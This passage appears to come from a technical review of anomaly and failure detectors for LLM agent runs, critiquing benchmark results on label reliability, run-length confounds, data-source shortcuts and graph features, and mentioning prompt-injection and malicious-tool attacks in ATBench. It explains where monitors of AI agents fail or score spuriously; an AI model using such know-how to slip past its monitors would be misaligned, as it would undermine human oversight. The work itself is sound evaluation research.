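| Normal actions only | One-class SVM | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | TAM | 0.42 |
| Normal actions only | BlindGuard | 0.42 |
| Normal actions and 5% of the anomalies | DeepSAD | 0.80 |
| All | XGBoost | 0.88 |

The Gemma models received no labelled examples, but their instructions described the agents and defined an anomaly, which is more information than an isolation forest gets. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and TAM flags nodes that differ unusually from their neighbours. DeepSAD is a neural method related to SVDD that also learns from a few labelled anomalies. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones.

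The best supervised method beats the best unsupervised one by 0.28. Ma and colleagues report a gap of about 0.20 in ADBench, a benchmark of ordinary tabular data, and conclude that failures of agent teams are unusually hard to find without labels. The supervised results may be somewhat inflated, though. Ma and colleagues split the data randomly by action, so actions from one run can end up in both the training and the test set, and XGBoost's features include an embedding of everything the agents had written so far in the run.

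TAM and BlindGuard did worse than guessing. Reversing their scores would give 0.58, but an operator without labels wouldn't know to do that. BlindGuard compares agents with their teammates, which may work poorly when each agent is designed to do a different job.

### Why DOMINANT's 0.70 is misleading

Some kinds of action fail far more often than others. Agents got the final reading wrong 43% of the time, but picked the wrong clue only 3.5% of the time. A detector can get a good ROC-AUC from this difference alone. Suppose a test has 100 final readings, 40 of them wrong, and 100 clue choices, 4 of them wrong. A detector scores every final reading 1 and every clue choice 0. It doesn't distinguish right readings from wrong ones, but its ROC-AUC is 0.76.

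Ma and colleagues also calculated the ROC-AUC within each kind of action, where this shortcut doesn't work. DOMINANT's average fell from 0.70 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while XGBoost still averaged 0.78. The largest Gemma model's average rose from 0.59 to 0.64, higher than that of every unsupervised and one-class method. So DOMINANT had mostly learned which kinds of action are error-prone, and a developer could identify those by checking a small sample of each kind.

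DOMINANT's alarms were also poor. Ma and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many actions as there were anomalies in the test set, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. All three were 27% for DOMINANT, 59% for XGBoost and 18% for random scores. These figures may be optimistic too, because an operator who doesn't know how many actions are anomalous can't choose a threshold this way.

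### Silent failures and first mistakes

Loud failures, which leave the puzzle unsolved, were often harder for unsupervised and one-class detectors to catch than silent ones, even after Ma and colleagues removed the silent formatting errors, which are easy to spot. For example, a final reading of 1,000,103 °C would leave the thermometer puzzle unsolved, but it looks as ordinary as the correct 1,000,104 °C. Only detectors trained on labelled failures caught the loud ones more easily, with the supervised methods reaching 0.80 to 0.88.

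Planning mistakes were the hardest to detect, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.51 across all methods. In the most difficult rooms, solving one puzzle can lock the instrument needed for another, so the agents have to choose the order carefully. In one room, starting with the scale looks harmless but eventually makes the room impossible to finish. These mistakes were always silent, because the agents could still solve the puzzle they had picked.

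Ma and colleagues also looked at puzzles with several mistakes, since an operator would most want to catch the first one before it causes others. On average, the detectors found 29% of the first mistakes, 47% of those in the middle and 29% of the last. DOMINANT found the most first mistakes, 53%, but only 2% of the last ones.

Being first in a chain explains little of this. Ma and colleagues compared recall on first mistakes with recall on the same kinds of action across the whole test set, and it was at most 0.04 lower on the first mistakes. The kinds of action that tend to go wrong first are hard to judge wherever they occur.

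### Whole runs with loops and detours

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, got much better results on whole runs. They recorded 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 of an assistant that researches and writes documents. (The first figure is probably a misprint. The paper's counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725, and its test results fit that total.)

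They labelled a run anomalous if it had any of three problems. An *error* is a failure status recorded in the trace. *Drift* is a departure from the path an expert specified for that request. A *cycle* is more than one call to the same agent or tool. Under the cycle rule, run L is anomalous, and so is any run in which the bug-fixing agent reads two files.

XGBoost classified 98.0% of the stock-market runs and 94.8% of the research runs correctly. SVDD, trained only on normal runs, reached 96.5% and 89.6%. K-means, which used no labels for training, reached 85.3% and 83.0%. Pathak and colleagues chose every method's settings using labelled validation data.

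These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the ROC-AUCs from MAADBench. Accuracy depends heavily on how common anomalies are, as the first row of the next table shows.

| Accuracy | MAADBench | Stock market | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner class | 80% | 62% | 64% |
| SVDD (a neural version on MAADBench) | 73% | 96% | 90% |
| XGBoost | 85% | 98% | 95% |

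On MAADBench, the neural version of SVDD is less accurate than a program that flags nothing. On the other two data sets, SVDD clearly beats a simple guess, so its results differ across the data sets because of real differences in performance as well as differences in the measure used.

Accuracy also hides false alarms when most runs are anomalous, as they are in the research-assistant and stock-market data sets. The precision and recall reported for the research assistant imply that the test set had only 49 normal runs and that SVDD flagged 12 of them, a false positive rate of 24%. For the stock-market assistant, it flagged 9 of 271 normal runs, or about 3%.

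The largest difference is how closely the features match the labels. Pathak and colleagues described each run by 16 features, including its number of steps and its number of distinct steps. A run with more steps than distinct steps probably repeated something, and the cycle label records repeated agents or tools. A detector with these features therefore only has to learn part of the labelling rule. The counts of steps, distinct steps, tools and agents were the most important features for both XGBoost and SVDD, which raises the question of how well a count of steps alone would do.

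The runs that the detectors missed support this explanation. XGBoost missed 13 anomalous stock-market runs, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. Many of the missed runs, like run U, took a short but wrong path without cycles or errors, so their counts looked normal. Nearly all the failures in MAADBench are of this kind, because the fixed routine leaves little room for extra steps and the mistake is in what an agent wrote or chose.

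"Silent" also means different things in the two studies. Pathak and colleagues use it for failures that give no clear error signal, yet 1,245 of their stock-market runs have a recorded error. They also list answers that omit requested information as silent failures, but their labels don't cover these. The 98% figure therefore measures how well a classifier finds loops, recorded errors and detours, and gives little evidence about failures that leave the path unchanged.

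### When the labels are a matter of judgement

A script can check for a wrong number or a repeated tool, but it is harder to judge whether an agent worked properly on the way to a correct result. A third data set, *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), addresses this question with 31,264 runs of an agent called OpenClaw on tool-use tasks, using six backbone models. Of these runs, 31,135 (over 99%) passed the tasks' own checks. A language model then labelled each run for problems in the process, such as ignoring an error or changing a file before establishing what the user meant, and found them in 2,904 (9.33%) of the runs that passed.

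To check the labels, two people independently labelled 300 of the runs as normal or anomalous. They agreed on 278 (92.7%). When most runs are normal, agreement this high is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable, because two people who each flagged a few runs at random would also agree most of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

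κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here kappa was 0.621. The only counts that give both published figures are 21 runs flagged by both people, 22 flagged by just one of them, and 257 flagged by neither, with all 22 disputed flags coming from the same person. One person therefore flagged 43 runs and the other 21. By chance, both would flag 1.0% of the runs and both would pass 79.7%, so pₑ is 80.7% and

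κ = (92.7 − 80.7) / (100 − 80.7) = 0.62.

When the stricter of the two labelers marked an anomaly, the other agreed less than half the time. If we score one labeler's labels against the other's, the F1 is 0.66. A detector that reached 0.66 against either labeler would agree with that labeler as well as the other one did, and a higher score would be hard to interpret.

Some of the disputed cases have no obvious answer. Suppose a user asks for compound interest without saying how often it compounds, and the agent assumes once a year and says so. That could be a sensible choice or a failure to resolve an ambiguity before acting. Liu and colleagues settled the disagreements partly with written rules for such cases, and ended up with 25 runs labeled anomalous.

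The labelling model had flagged all 25 anomalous runs, plus 20 that the final human labels count as normal, so 44% of its flags were wrong. Suppose a perfect detector scored the 25 anomalous runs above all the others and ranked the others at random. Its ROC-AUC would be 1 against the human labels but only 0.78 against the model's labels, because 20 of the 45 flagged runs would be scattered among the normal runs. A worse detector that tended to make the same mistakes as the labelling model could easily score higher against the model's labels.

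In the published results, a detector's score depends a lot on the choice of labels. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a fairly small language model, on the model-made labels. It reached an F1 of 0.729 against other model-made labels, but 0.583 against the human ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since anomalies are rarer in the human labels. Still, the model-made labels have an F1 of only 0.71 against the human labels.

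A written definition of the anomalies helped about as much as training did. GPT-5.4, which had no special training, improved its score against the human labels from 0.286 to 0.557 when its instructions included the full guide to the categories. Gemma 4 31B, also without special training, scored 0.750 with the guide. These figures are rough because there were only 25 anomalous runs, and the 95% interval for Gemma's score is 0.604 to 0.862. But they suggest that much of the task is knowing what the labellers meant by an anomaly, and a detector that only compares runs with each other doesn't have that information.

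Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy. Pathak and colleagues report kappas of 0.976 and 0.806 between their two annotators, and claim that XGBoost and SVDD outperform this agreement. If both annotators flagged about as many runs as the final labels do, those kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 99% and 91%. By that estimate, XGBoost outperforms the annotators only on the research runs, and SVDD doesn't outperform them on either data set.

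Researchers can avoid most disputes about labels by creating the errors themselves. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took good runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the run. Human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the assigned categories in a sample of 500 runs. However, a detector may learn to recognise the edits. Half of the 63,484 runs are anomalous, and these contain only errors that the researchers thought to insert.

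### What the tests show about graphs

MAADBench is the only one of these data sets on which researchers compared graph detectors with others, and the graphs didn't clearly help. With all the labels, G-Safeguard, which uses a graph of the agents and their messages, scored 0.83, while XGBoost and a random forest scored 0.88 and 0.86 without a graph. With 5% of the anomalies labelled, G-Safeguard and DeepSAD tied at 0.80, while GGAD, another graph method, scored 0.52. DOMINANT led the one-class methods overall, but it no longer led when they were compared within each kind of action.

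Even a clear win for the graph detectors would have been hard to interpret, because they received different information from the other detectors. Their graphs contained each agent's standing instructions and its reasoning, while the other detectors received token counts, timings and embeddings of the earlier text. Ma and colleagues didn't test what the edges contribute by keeping all of that information the same and changing only which steps the edges join.

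MAADBench is also a poor test of whether graph structure helps. An edge in its graphs means that one agent acted after another, and the routine mostly fixes that order in advance. A run with a wrong thermometer reading can therefore have the same edges as a run with the right one. This makes the result weak evidence about agents that choose their own path, such as the bug-fixing agent in N, U and L.

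The agents in the other two main data sets had more freedom, but nobody has reported a graph detector's results on them. Pathak and colleagues reduced each path to counts, and Liu and colleagues tested language models that read each run as text. None of these tests used dependency edges, so they can't show whether knowing which step relied on which helps.

OpenClawBench offers a simple baseline for graph detectors. To decide which runs to examine more closely, Liu and colleagues added up risky steps, such as file changes and errors, using weights chosen by hand. On 233 labelled runs, this sum had a ROC-AUC of 0.756 against labels made by a model, and 0.719 with all the weights set to 1. These runs came from a larger sample with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-risk runs, which probably makes the ROC-AUC higher than it would be on an ordinary mix. The sum needs no training and doesn't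 use the graph's edges, yet it ranked anomalies on these runs better than DOMINANT did on MAADBench.

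## How much of an anomaly score is only the length of the run?

The sum of risky steps ranked the OpenClaw runs fairly well, but part of its ROC-AUC of 0.756 may come from length, because a longer run has more chances to include a risky step. Many of the detectors described so far could have the same problem, since they score steps or edges and then combine those scores into one number for the run. How much length matters depends on how they combine the scores.

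### Sums, maxima and averages

Suppose nothing is wrong with any run, and each step's score is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most steps then score low and a few score high.

If a detector sums the step scores, a run of n steps scores n on average, with a standard deviation of √n. Runs of 50 steps score about 50, give or take 7, and runs of 10 steps score about 10, give or take 3, so nearly every long run outranks every short one.

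The highest step score also rises with length, but more slowly. Imagine n alarm clocks that each ring after a random time from the same distribution. The first one rings after 1/n on average. With n − 1 clocks left, the next ring comes 1/(n − 1) later, and so on, until the last clock takes an average of 1 more. The time of the last ring corresponds to the highest of n step scores, so

expected maximum = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

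This gives 2.93 for 10 steps and 4.50 for 50.

The average step score doesn't rise with the length of the run, but its standard deviation is 1/√n for a run of n steps, so short runs get the most extreme averages. With a threshold of 1.5, a normal run of 10 steps is about 70 times as likely to exceed the threshold as a normal run of 50.

Some detectors flag a run as soon as any step looks wrong. If each normal step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a normal run of n steps has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being flagged. The table includes the lengths of runs N and L.

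| Steps in a normal run | 5 (as in N) | 10 | 15 (as in L) | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected maximum | 2.28 | 2.93 | 3.32 | 4.50 |
| Chance that the average exceeds 1.5 | 13.2% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 4.9% | 9.6% | 14.0% | 39.5% |

For maxima, we can also calculate how length affects the ranking without assuming an exponential distribution. N and L have 20 steps in total, 15 of them in L. If all the steps are alike, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so L outranks N 75% of the time. In a test where every bad run has 50 steps and every good run has 10, the maximum would reach a ROC-AUC of 50/60, or 0.83, even if no step were abnormal. Length affects sums even more, and with exponential scores L would outrank N 99% of the time.

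Steps in real runs resemble each other, which weakens the effect of length on the maximum. If all edits in L shared one score and all test runs shared another, L would have only five different step scores, like N, and its maximum would be no higher on average. Its sum would still grow with the number of steps.

The edge-count score that put L (10) above U (6) is a sum. Of the other detectors described earlier, LumiMAS uses an average, TraceAegis flags a run if any unit is bad, and DOMINANT can use either a maximum or an average.

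### How different are the lengths?

These effects distort an evaluation only if good and bad runs differ in length. Length is then a *confound*, a property that differs between the good and bad runs in a test and raises the score but is not the abnormality the detector is meant to find.

Coding agents often take more steps when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two sets of real bug reports. On one set, failed runs had around 20 more steps than successful ones for OpenHands and SWE-agent, and 49 more for Prometheus. On the other set, failed runs had 44 more steps for OpenHands, 22 more for SWE-agent and 74 more for Prometheus.

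A test's stopping rule can also create the difference in length between successful and failed runs. In the robot-control tests of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the simulator stopped when the robot succeeded and otherwise ran to the step limit. Successful attempts had a median of 13 planning steps, and failed ones had a median of 28. The number of planning steps alone gave a ROC-AUC of 1.000, so any score that rose steadily with length would have looked like a perfect failure detector. Agent benchmarks that stop on success and cut off other runs at a fixed limit have the same flaw.

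### Counting steps in customer-service runs

Naagarajan and Streif compared simple counts with several detectors in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They recorded 660 runs in which a small Llama model handled airline and retail requests from a simulated customer on tau-bench. The 64 runs that left the database in the right state served as the reference set. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human before finishing the task.

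They rebuilt two published kinds of detector for the comparison. The cycle detector, which follows George and colleagues, counts repeated tool calls and repeated transitions between tools, then adds the highest similarity between any two non-adjacent agent messages. The graph detector, a much simplified version of SentinelAgent, calculates the share of a run's tool-to-tool transitions that don't appear in the successful runs, then adds the rate at which the agent calls the same tool twice in a row.

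A third detector uses the model's *activations*, the numbers its neural network computes as it processes text. It measures how far the activations before each step are from their average in the successful runs, and uses the largest distance as the run's score.

| Score | ROC-AUC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
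| Cycle detection | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
| Graph rarity | 0.619 | not reported | not reported |
| Text of the agent's messages | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting steps scored higher than both structural detectors. Its lead over the cycle detector may be chance, because there were so few successful runs and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.652 to 0.777 for steps, 0.592 to 0.750 for cycles). But the cycle detector should have been able to do better, because it used the arguments of the tool calls and the text of the messages. Two of its parts also tend to grow with the length of the run. The number of repeats is a sum, and the highest similarity is a maximum over all pairs of messages, and a longer run has many more pairs.

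Looking for loops was a poor way to detect these failures. The part of the detector that counts repeats scored above zero on only 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of successful ones. Using only whether that score was above zero would give a ROC-AUC of 0.566, and the full score gave 0.570.

Transcript length was also an unreliable predictor of failure. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks, where length scored 0.456 as a predictor. The retail set had only 18 successes, too few to distinguish that score from chance (0.5). Across eleven test sets, which included maths and finance questions, length scored between 0.46 and 0.82.

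The activation detector uses a maximum, so its score should grow with length too. To check this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a straight line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length,

score = a + b × log(length) + residual,

and calculated the ROC-AUC again from the residuals, the part of each score that the line doesn't explain. It fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the correction removed about 38% of the detector's lead over guessing.

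The 0.679 is a rough estimate of what the activations add. If an agent runs longer because it is failing, correcting for length also removes part of the real signal. The correction used text length, but step count predicted failure better, so some of the effect of step count may remain. The correction also used one line for airline and retail runs, though length affects them differently. The result on retail tasks alone is easier to interpret. Transcript length did not help predict failure there, so it can hardly explain the 0.794 that the activations reached.

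On seven other sets of questions, covering maths and finance, transcript length beat the activations on two and tied with them on a third.

### What do dependency edges add to run size?

A graph detector could avoid the problem if its edges carried information that simple counts don't. Zhao tested this for dependency edges in *GRADE*. The experiments train a model on labelled failures, so they show whether graph features contain useful information, not how well an unsupervised detector would use it. If the features added nothing even with labels, a detector without labels would be unlikely to benefit from them.

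The tests cover 3,114 runs from six data sets: two on database tasks, three on coding and one on web browsing. The baseline is a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of failure from a weighted sum of four measures of *run size*: the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. In three of the data sets, these four counts carry no more information than the number of steps alone.

Zhao then added four summaries of the dependency edges, all divided by the number of steps n:

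- density, the number of edges
- depth, the number of edges in the longest chain
- blast, the largest number of later steps that use one step
- audit, the largest number of earlier steps that one step uses

The gain is how much ROC-AUC increases when these are added to the baseline. The last two columns show results with the real edges replaced by other graphs, explained below.

| Data set | Run size alone | With real edges | With full history | With rewired edges |
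|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.618 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.713 |
| Web | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.761 |

The real edges helped on the first three data sets but not on the other three. However, each of those gains failed at least one further check.

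The SWE-agent data contain 600 runs of only 35 tasks, so the model could learn which tasks are hard. When Zhao put all runs of each task in either training or testing, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. On tau-bench, the same check reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028. Resampling tasks gives the tau-bench gain an uncertainty range from a small loss to a gain of 0.100.

SWE-Gym had the largest gain, 0.142, but this became a loss of 0.006 when the baseline also included 1/n and log n. A linear model of run size can't represent a curved relationship between length and failure, and the dependency features had apparently been capturing the curvature.

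### A graph that only restates length

The full-history graph links every step to every earlier one, so a run of n steps always has n(n − 1)/2 dependency edges. Its density is (n − 1)/2, and its depth, blast and audit are all (n − 1)/n, so all four depend only on the length of the run. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of steps, yet it still grows with length, from 2 for N to 7 for L.

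On SWE-Gym, this graph scored 0.828, higher than the 0.804 scored with the real edges. The graph only gives the model 1/n in addition to n, and that nonlinear term helps on this data set.

Checking that a graph is sparse doesn't rule out this problem. If each step links only to the one before it, as in a plain chain of execution edges, depth and density are both 1 − 1/n and blast and audit are both 1/n, so all four depend only on the length of the run. This chain beat the real dependency edges on three of the six data sets.

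### Rewired graphs

A fairer comparison keeps the counts of the real graph and changes only which steps its edges join. For example, with added logging, N has the dependency edges 2 → 3 and 3 → 4, which rewiring might change to 1 → 3 and 2 → 4. The edit and the tests would still each use one earlier step, but it would be the wrong step.

Zhao's main comparison is between the real graph and a *degree-matched* one, in which the edges are rewired but every step keeps its number of earlier sources. If the real edges predict failure better than the rewired ones, it matters which steps they join. If both predict it equally well, the number of sources per step is enough to explain the result.

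The real edges did not do better, contrary to the prediction Zhao registered before running the test. The average difference across the six data sets was −0.0003. The largest lead was 0.011, on tau-bench, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for testing six data sets.

The result depends heavily on how the edges are rewired. On tau-bench, the real edges scored 0.665, and edges placed at random between earlier and later steps scored 0.614. Rewiring that kept each step's number of sources scored 0.654, so most of the real edges' lead over random ones comes from how many sources each step has. In a separate test with graph neural networks, the real edges beat a rewired version in 11 of 12 comparisons, but that version kept only the total number of edges, so this lead may also come from the number of sources per step.

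The test also had limited power. Density and audit are the same in the real and the degree-matched graph, so only depth and blast could differ. In N, the rewiring shortens the longest chain from two edges to one and leaves the other three features unchanged. For five of the six data sets, Zhao used 25 rewired graphs, too few for any result to be significant after the correction. More graphs would probably not have changed the conclusion, since the real edges did better by at most 0.003 on those five data sets and did worse on three of them. But different features or a more flexible model might capture information in the connections that these four features miss.

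### Does the signal transfer?

An operator with a new agent may only have examples of failures from other agents, so Zhao also trained the logistic model on five data sets and tested it on the sixth.

| Data set left out | Run size | Dependency features | Both | Run size with rewired edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.436 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| SWE-agent | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
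| SWE-Gym | 0.359 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.481 |
| OpenHands | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.696 | 0.697 |
| tau2-bench | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.663 | 0.668 |
| Web | 0.766 | 0.663 | 0.643 | 0.594 |

Predictions based on run size were worse than guessing on tau-bench and SWE-Gym, because the relationship learned from other data was reversed there. An unsupervised score that rises with length relies on a similar assumption, that long runs are bad, and its operator has no labels to check it against.

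The dependency features stayed above 0.5 every time. Their average is barely higher than run size's (0.61 against 0.60), so their advantage is that they never failed badly. Even this depends on the model, because the dependency features fell below 0.5 on four of the six data sets when Zhao replaced the logistic regression with a model that fits curves.

The real edges scored much higher than the rewired ones on SWE-Gym, 0.590 against 0.481, but the training data still included the two other coding data sets. When Zhao removed those as well, the real edges scored 0.343 and the rewired ones 0.379. This also left less training data, so it isn't clear whether the real edges' earlier higher score depended on having other coding runs or just on having more runs.

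Zhao lists further limits. Nearly all the data are about coding and databases, three data sets mix runs from different backbones, and the rules for drawing dependency edges are heuristics. The runs are also fairly short, and most edges join nearby steps, so the tests provide little evidence about agents that rely on something they read hundreds of steps earlier. Zhao's own attempts at unsupervised detection gave weak results that varied between detectors.

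### Correcting a score for length

The edge-count score shows what two common corrections do. The table compares N, U and L with ordinary runs that needed one or two retries.

| Run | Steps | Edge-count score | Divided by number of edges | After regression on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One retry | 7 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two retries | 9 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| U | 5 | 6 | 1.50 | 6 |
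| L | 15 | 10 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each retry adds two steps to a run and two points to its score, so an ordinary run's score always equals its number of steps minus 5. The regression predicts a score of 10 for L, which matches its actual score, and 0 for U, which scored 6. Both corrections move U to the top of the ranking.

Dividing the score by length is the easiest correction, but it works only for scores that grow in proportion to length. It fails for the full-history graph, where the number of edges grows with the square of the length. It also leaves short runs with the most variable scores and, like any average, can hide a few odd steps in a long run.

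For sums, a developer can correct for the variation by subtracting the expected total and dividing by √n instead of n. For maxima, they can calculate how often a normal run of the same length would reach the same value. With the exponential scores used above, the highest step score is at least 4.5 in 11% of normal runs with 10 steps and 43% of those with 50. Both calculations assume independent steps, so they will overcorrect if neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores.

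**Regression** doesn't need that assumption or any labels, but it does need the right curve, as the SWE-Gym result shows, and enough runs at each length. Run L is longer than any run in its reference set, so its residual of 0 depends on extending the fitted line from 9 steps to 15.

**Comparing runs of similar length** avoids choosing a curve. U stands out among ordinary five-step runs, which all score 0. L has no comparable runs, and the detector should report that instead of a score. Long runs are often rare, so this problem is likely to come up where length matters most.

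Researchers can test a detector more strictly by comparing runs on the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For a given agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same task, successful runs were longer. One likely reason is that hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. However, the same-task comparison also mixes different agents, and stronger agents may work in longer runs.

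*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. In one example, an agent fixed one Django bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, although it can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at either task.

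In the large data sets examined, over 99.93% of the pairs that determine the overall ROC-AUC compare different tasks or agents. For a fixed task and agent, the failure predictors tested had an ROC-AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, though they improved later. Most of the data can't contribute to this comparison, because only 22% to 28% of the combinations of agent and task in the three main data sets included both a success and a failure.

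Another option is to cut every run to the same number of opening steps, as *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* suggests. This removes all differences in length, but it only tests whether a detector can recognise trouble early. The cut has to be a fixed number of steps because a detector that checks each run at its halfway point indirectly uses the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working.

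**Rewired graphs** are a narrower test than the other methods because they show only whether the connections in a dependency graph matter beyond the counts. This makes them more useful for testing a detector than for correcting individual scores. They can't show that the counts are unaffected by run length, because the real and rewired graphs have the same counts.

### When length should stay in the score

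The regression gave L a score of 0, which is right if the operator is looking for attacks, since L did nothing that an ordinary run doesn't do. But a run with 100 retries would also get 0, because its uncorrected score is exactly what its length predicts. Correcting for length therefore removes the evidence of a runaway loop, which is the length of the run.

A simple count of steps may be enough when an agent fails by reaching its step limit, or when the operator is mainly concerned about the cost of long runs. In these cases, a graph detector has to outperform the step count to justify its complexity. Unusually short runs can also reveal a problem, such as an agent that hands every customer to a human after one step.

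An operator who cares about both loops and attacks can keep two scores, one for length and one corrected for length. For the bug-fixing agent, L would trigger an alarm only for its length, and U only for its edges. A reviewer would then know to check what L cost and what U sent. Adding the two scores would lose that information, and a long enough run could outrank U again.

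## What else can pass for an anomaly?

Correcting for run length removes only one confound. The good and bad runs in a test may also come from different data sets or use different backbone models, and the way researchers create or label the bad runs can introduce other differences between them.

### Runs from different data sets

To test Skynet, Zhang and colleagues took all the normal runs from ETO, a collection of agent runs in AlfWorld (household tasks described in text), SciWorld (science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They trained on 4,494 of these runs and tested on another 562. The 808 anomalous runs came from three benchmarks published by other groups: 111 from Agent-SafetyBench, which tests agents for unsafe behaviour, 200 ordinary failures from AgentErrorBench, and 497 attacks and failures from ATBench.

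The table shows the share of runs flagged by Skynet and by four of the detectors it was compared with. Guardian models the communication between agents as a changing graph, F-GAE is a graph autoencoder designed for industrial equipment, and CoLA is a general-purpose graph detector.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentErrorBench | ATBench | Normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 0.89% |
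| Guardian | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 0.18% |
| F-GAE | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 2.14% |
| TraceAegis | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% | 3.38% |
| CoLA | 100% | 7.0% | 50.3% | 5.87% |

Skynet found 722 of the 808 anomalous runs (89.36%) and flagged five of the 562 normal ones. All 86 runs it missed came from ATBench.

Every normal run in this test comes from ETO, the collection Skynet trained on, and every anomalous run comes from elsewhere. A detector that flagged every run from outside ETO would therefore find all 808 anomalous runs with no false alarms. Data sets can differ in their tasks, their tools and how a program converts their logs into steps. Suppose another group records a copy of run N, but its log calls the edit a "patch". Two of the four edges are now new, so this harmless run scores 1/2, not far below the 3/4 for run U.

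The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains that when outliers come from a different collection of graphs, their attributes, connections and mix of classes can all change together, so one can't tell from a good score which change the detector picked up.

The near-perfect results on two of the benchmarks are consistent with this explanation. Skynet found every failure in all 17 categories of AgentErrorBench, including invented facts and misjudged progress, which may not change the steps of a run much. F-GAE found nearly all of them, although it wasn't designed for agents. Either these failures leave strong traces in the graph, or the traces come from the way the benchmark was built.

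Zhang and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the graph detectors they compared with Skynet. They deleted the raw text, keeping only features such as role, action type, tool and status, and they normalised node and edge counts so that a graph's size couldn't determine its score. But tools and action types can still identify a data set, and some of Skynet's structural features also depend on run length.

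They present independently published benchmarks as a strength, because nobody could have designed the anomalies to suit the detector. That is an advantage, but independent benchmarks are also more likely to differ from ETO in irrelevant ways.

Other results suggest that Skynet does more than recognise unfamiliar data. AgentErrorBench also contains runs in AlfWorld and WebShop, so its tasks partly overlap with the normal ones. CoLA flagged 7.0% of the AgentErrorBench runs and 5.87% of the normal runs, so not every graph detector easily separates the two. Within ATBench, Skynet found all 25 runs with malicious tools but only 74% of those with indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. If Skynet only recognised unfamiliar data, it would have no obvious reason to detect one kind of attack more often than the other, unless the attacks also involved different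 tools or tasks.

The test therefore doesn't show that Skynet's result is spurious, or how much of it is real. The best check would be to score normal runs from a second source, ideally successful runs that the same groups recorded in the same way as the anomalous ones. If Skynet flagged 2% of the successful runs recorded like those in AgentErrorBench, its 100% recall there would be impressive, but if it flagged 90%, it would mostly be detecting the source.

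Zhang and colleagues could run an easier check, without new data, by leaving SciWorld out of the training set and then scoring its normal runs. If Skynet flagged many of them, that would show that unfamiliar tasks alone can cause an alarm. A low share would be less conclusive, because all three parts of ETO come from one collection and may have been logged in the same way.

If one run in a hundred is bad, Skynet's published rates imply about 89 correct alarms and 88 false ones per 10,000 runs. If a harmless change, such as renaming a tool, raised the false positive rate to 10%, an operator would get 990 false alarms instead of 88.

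The comparisons between detectors also need some caution. F-GAE's precision of 90.12% on ATBench implies about 46 false alarms, but its false positive rate of 2.14% implies only 12. Skynet's full detector found 89.36% of the anomalous runs in one experiment and 94.80% in another on the same data. In the second experiment, recall fell to 90.59% without the structural encoder and to 90.72% without the altered copies. Both drops are smaller than the difference between the full detector's two results, so they may be due to chance. Replacing the 150 cluster centres with a single one reduced recall to 65.59%, a drop much less likely to be due to chance.

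### The backbone and the simulated user

Runs from a single data set may still use different backbones. In MAADBench, agents got 68.4% of their actions right on DeepSeek-R1 and 89.1% on Claude Opus 4.8, with the other three backbones at 78.3%, 82.2% and 85.0%. On a test with equal numbers of actions from all five, a detector that scored each action by its backbone's failure rate would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.62, even though it could not tell right actions from wrong ones by the same backbone. The best detector that used no labels reached only 0.60 on MAADBench.

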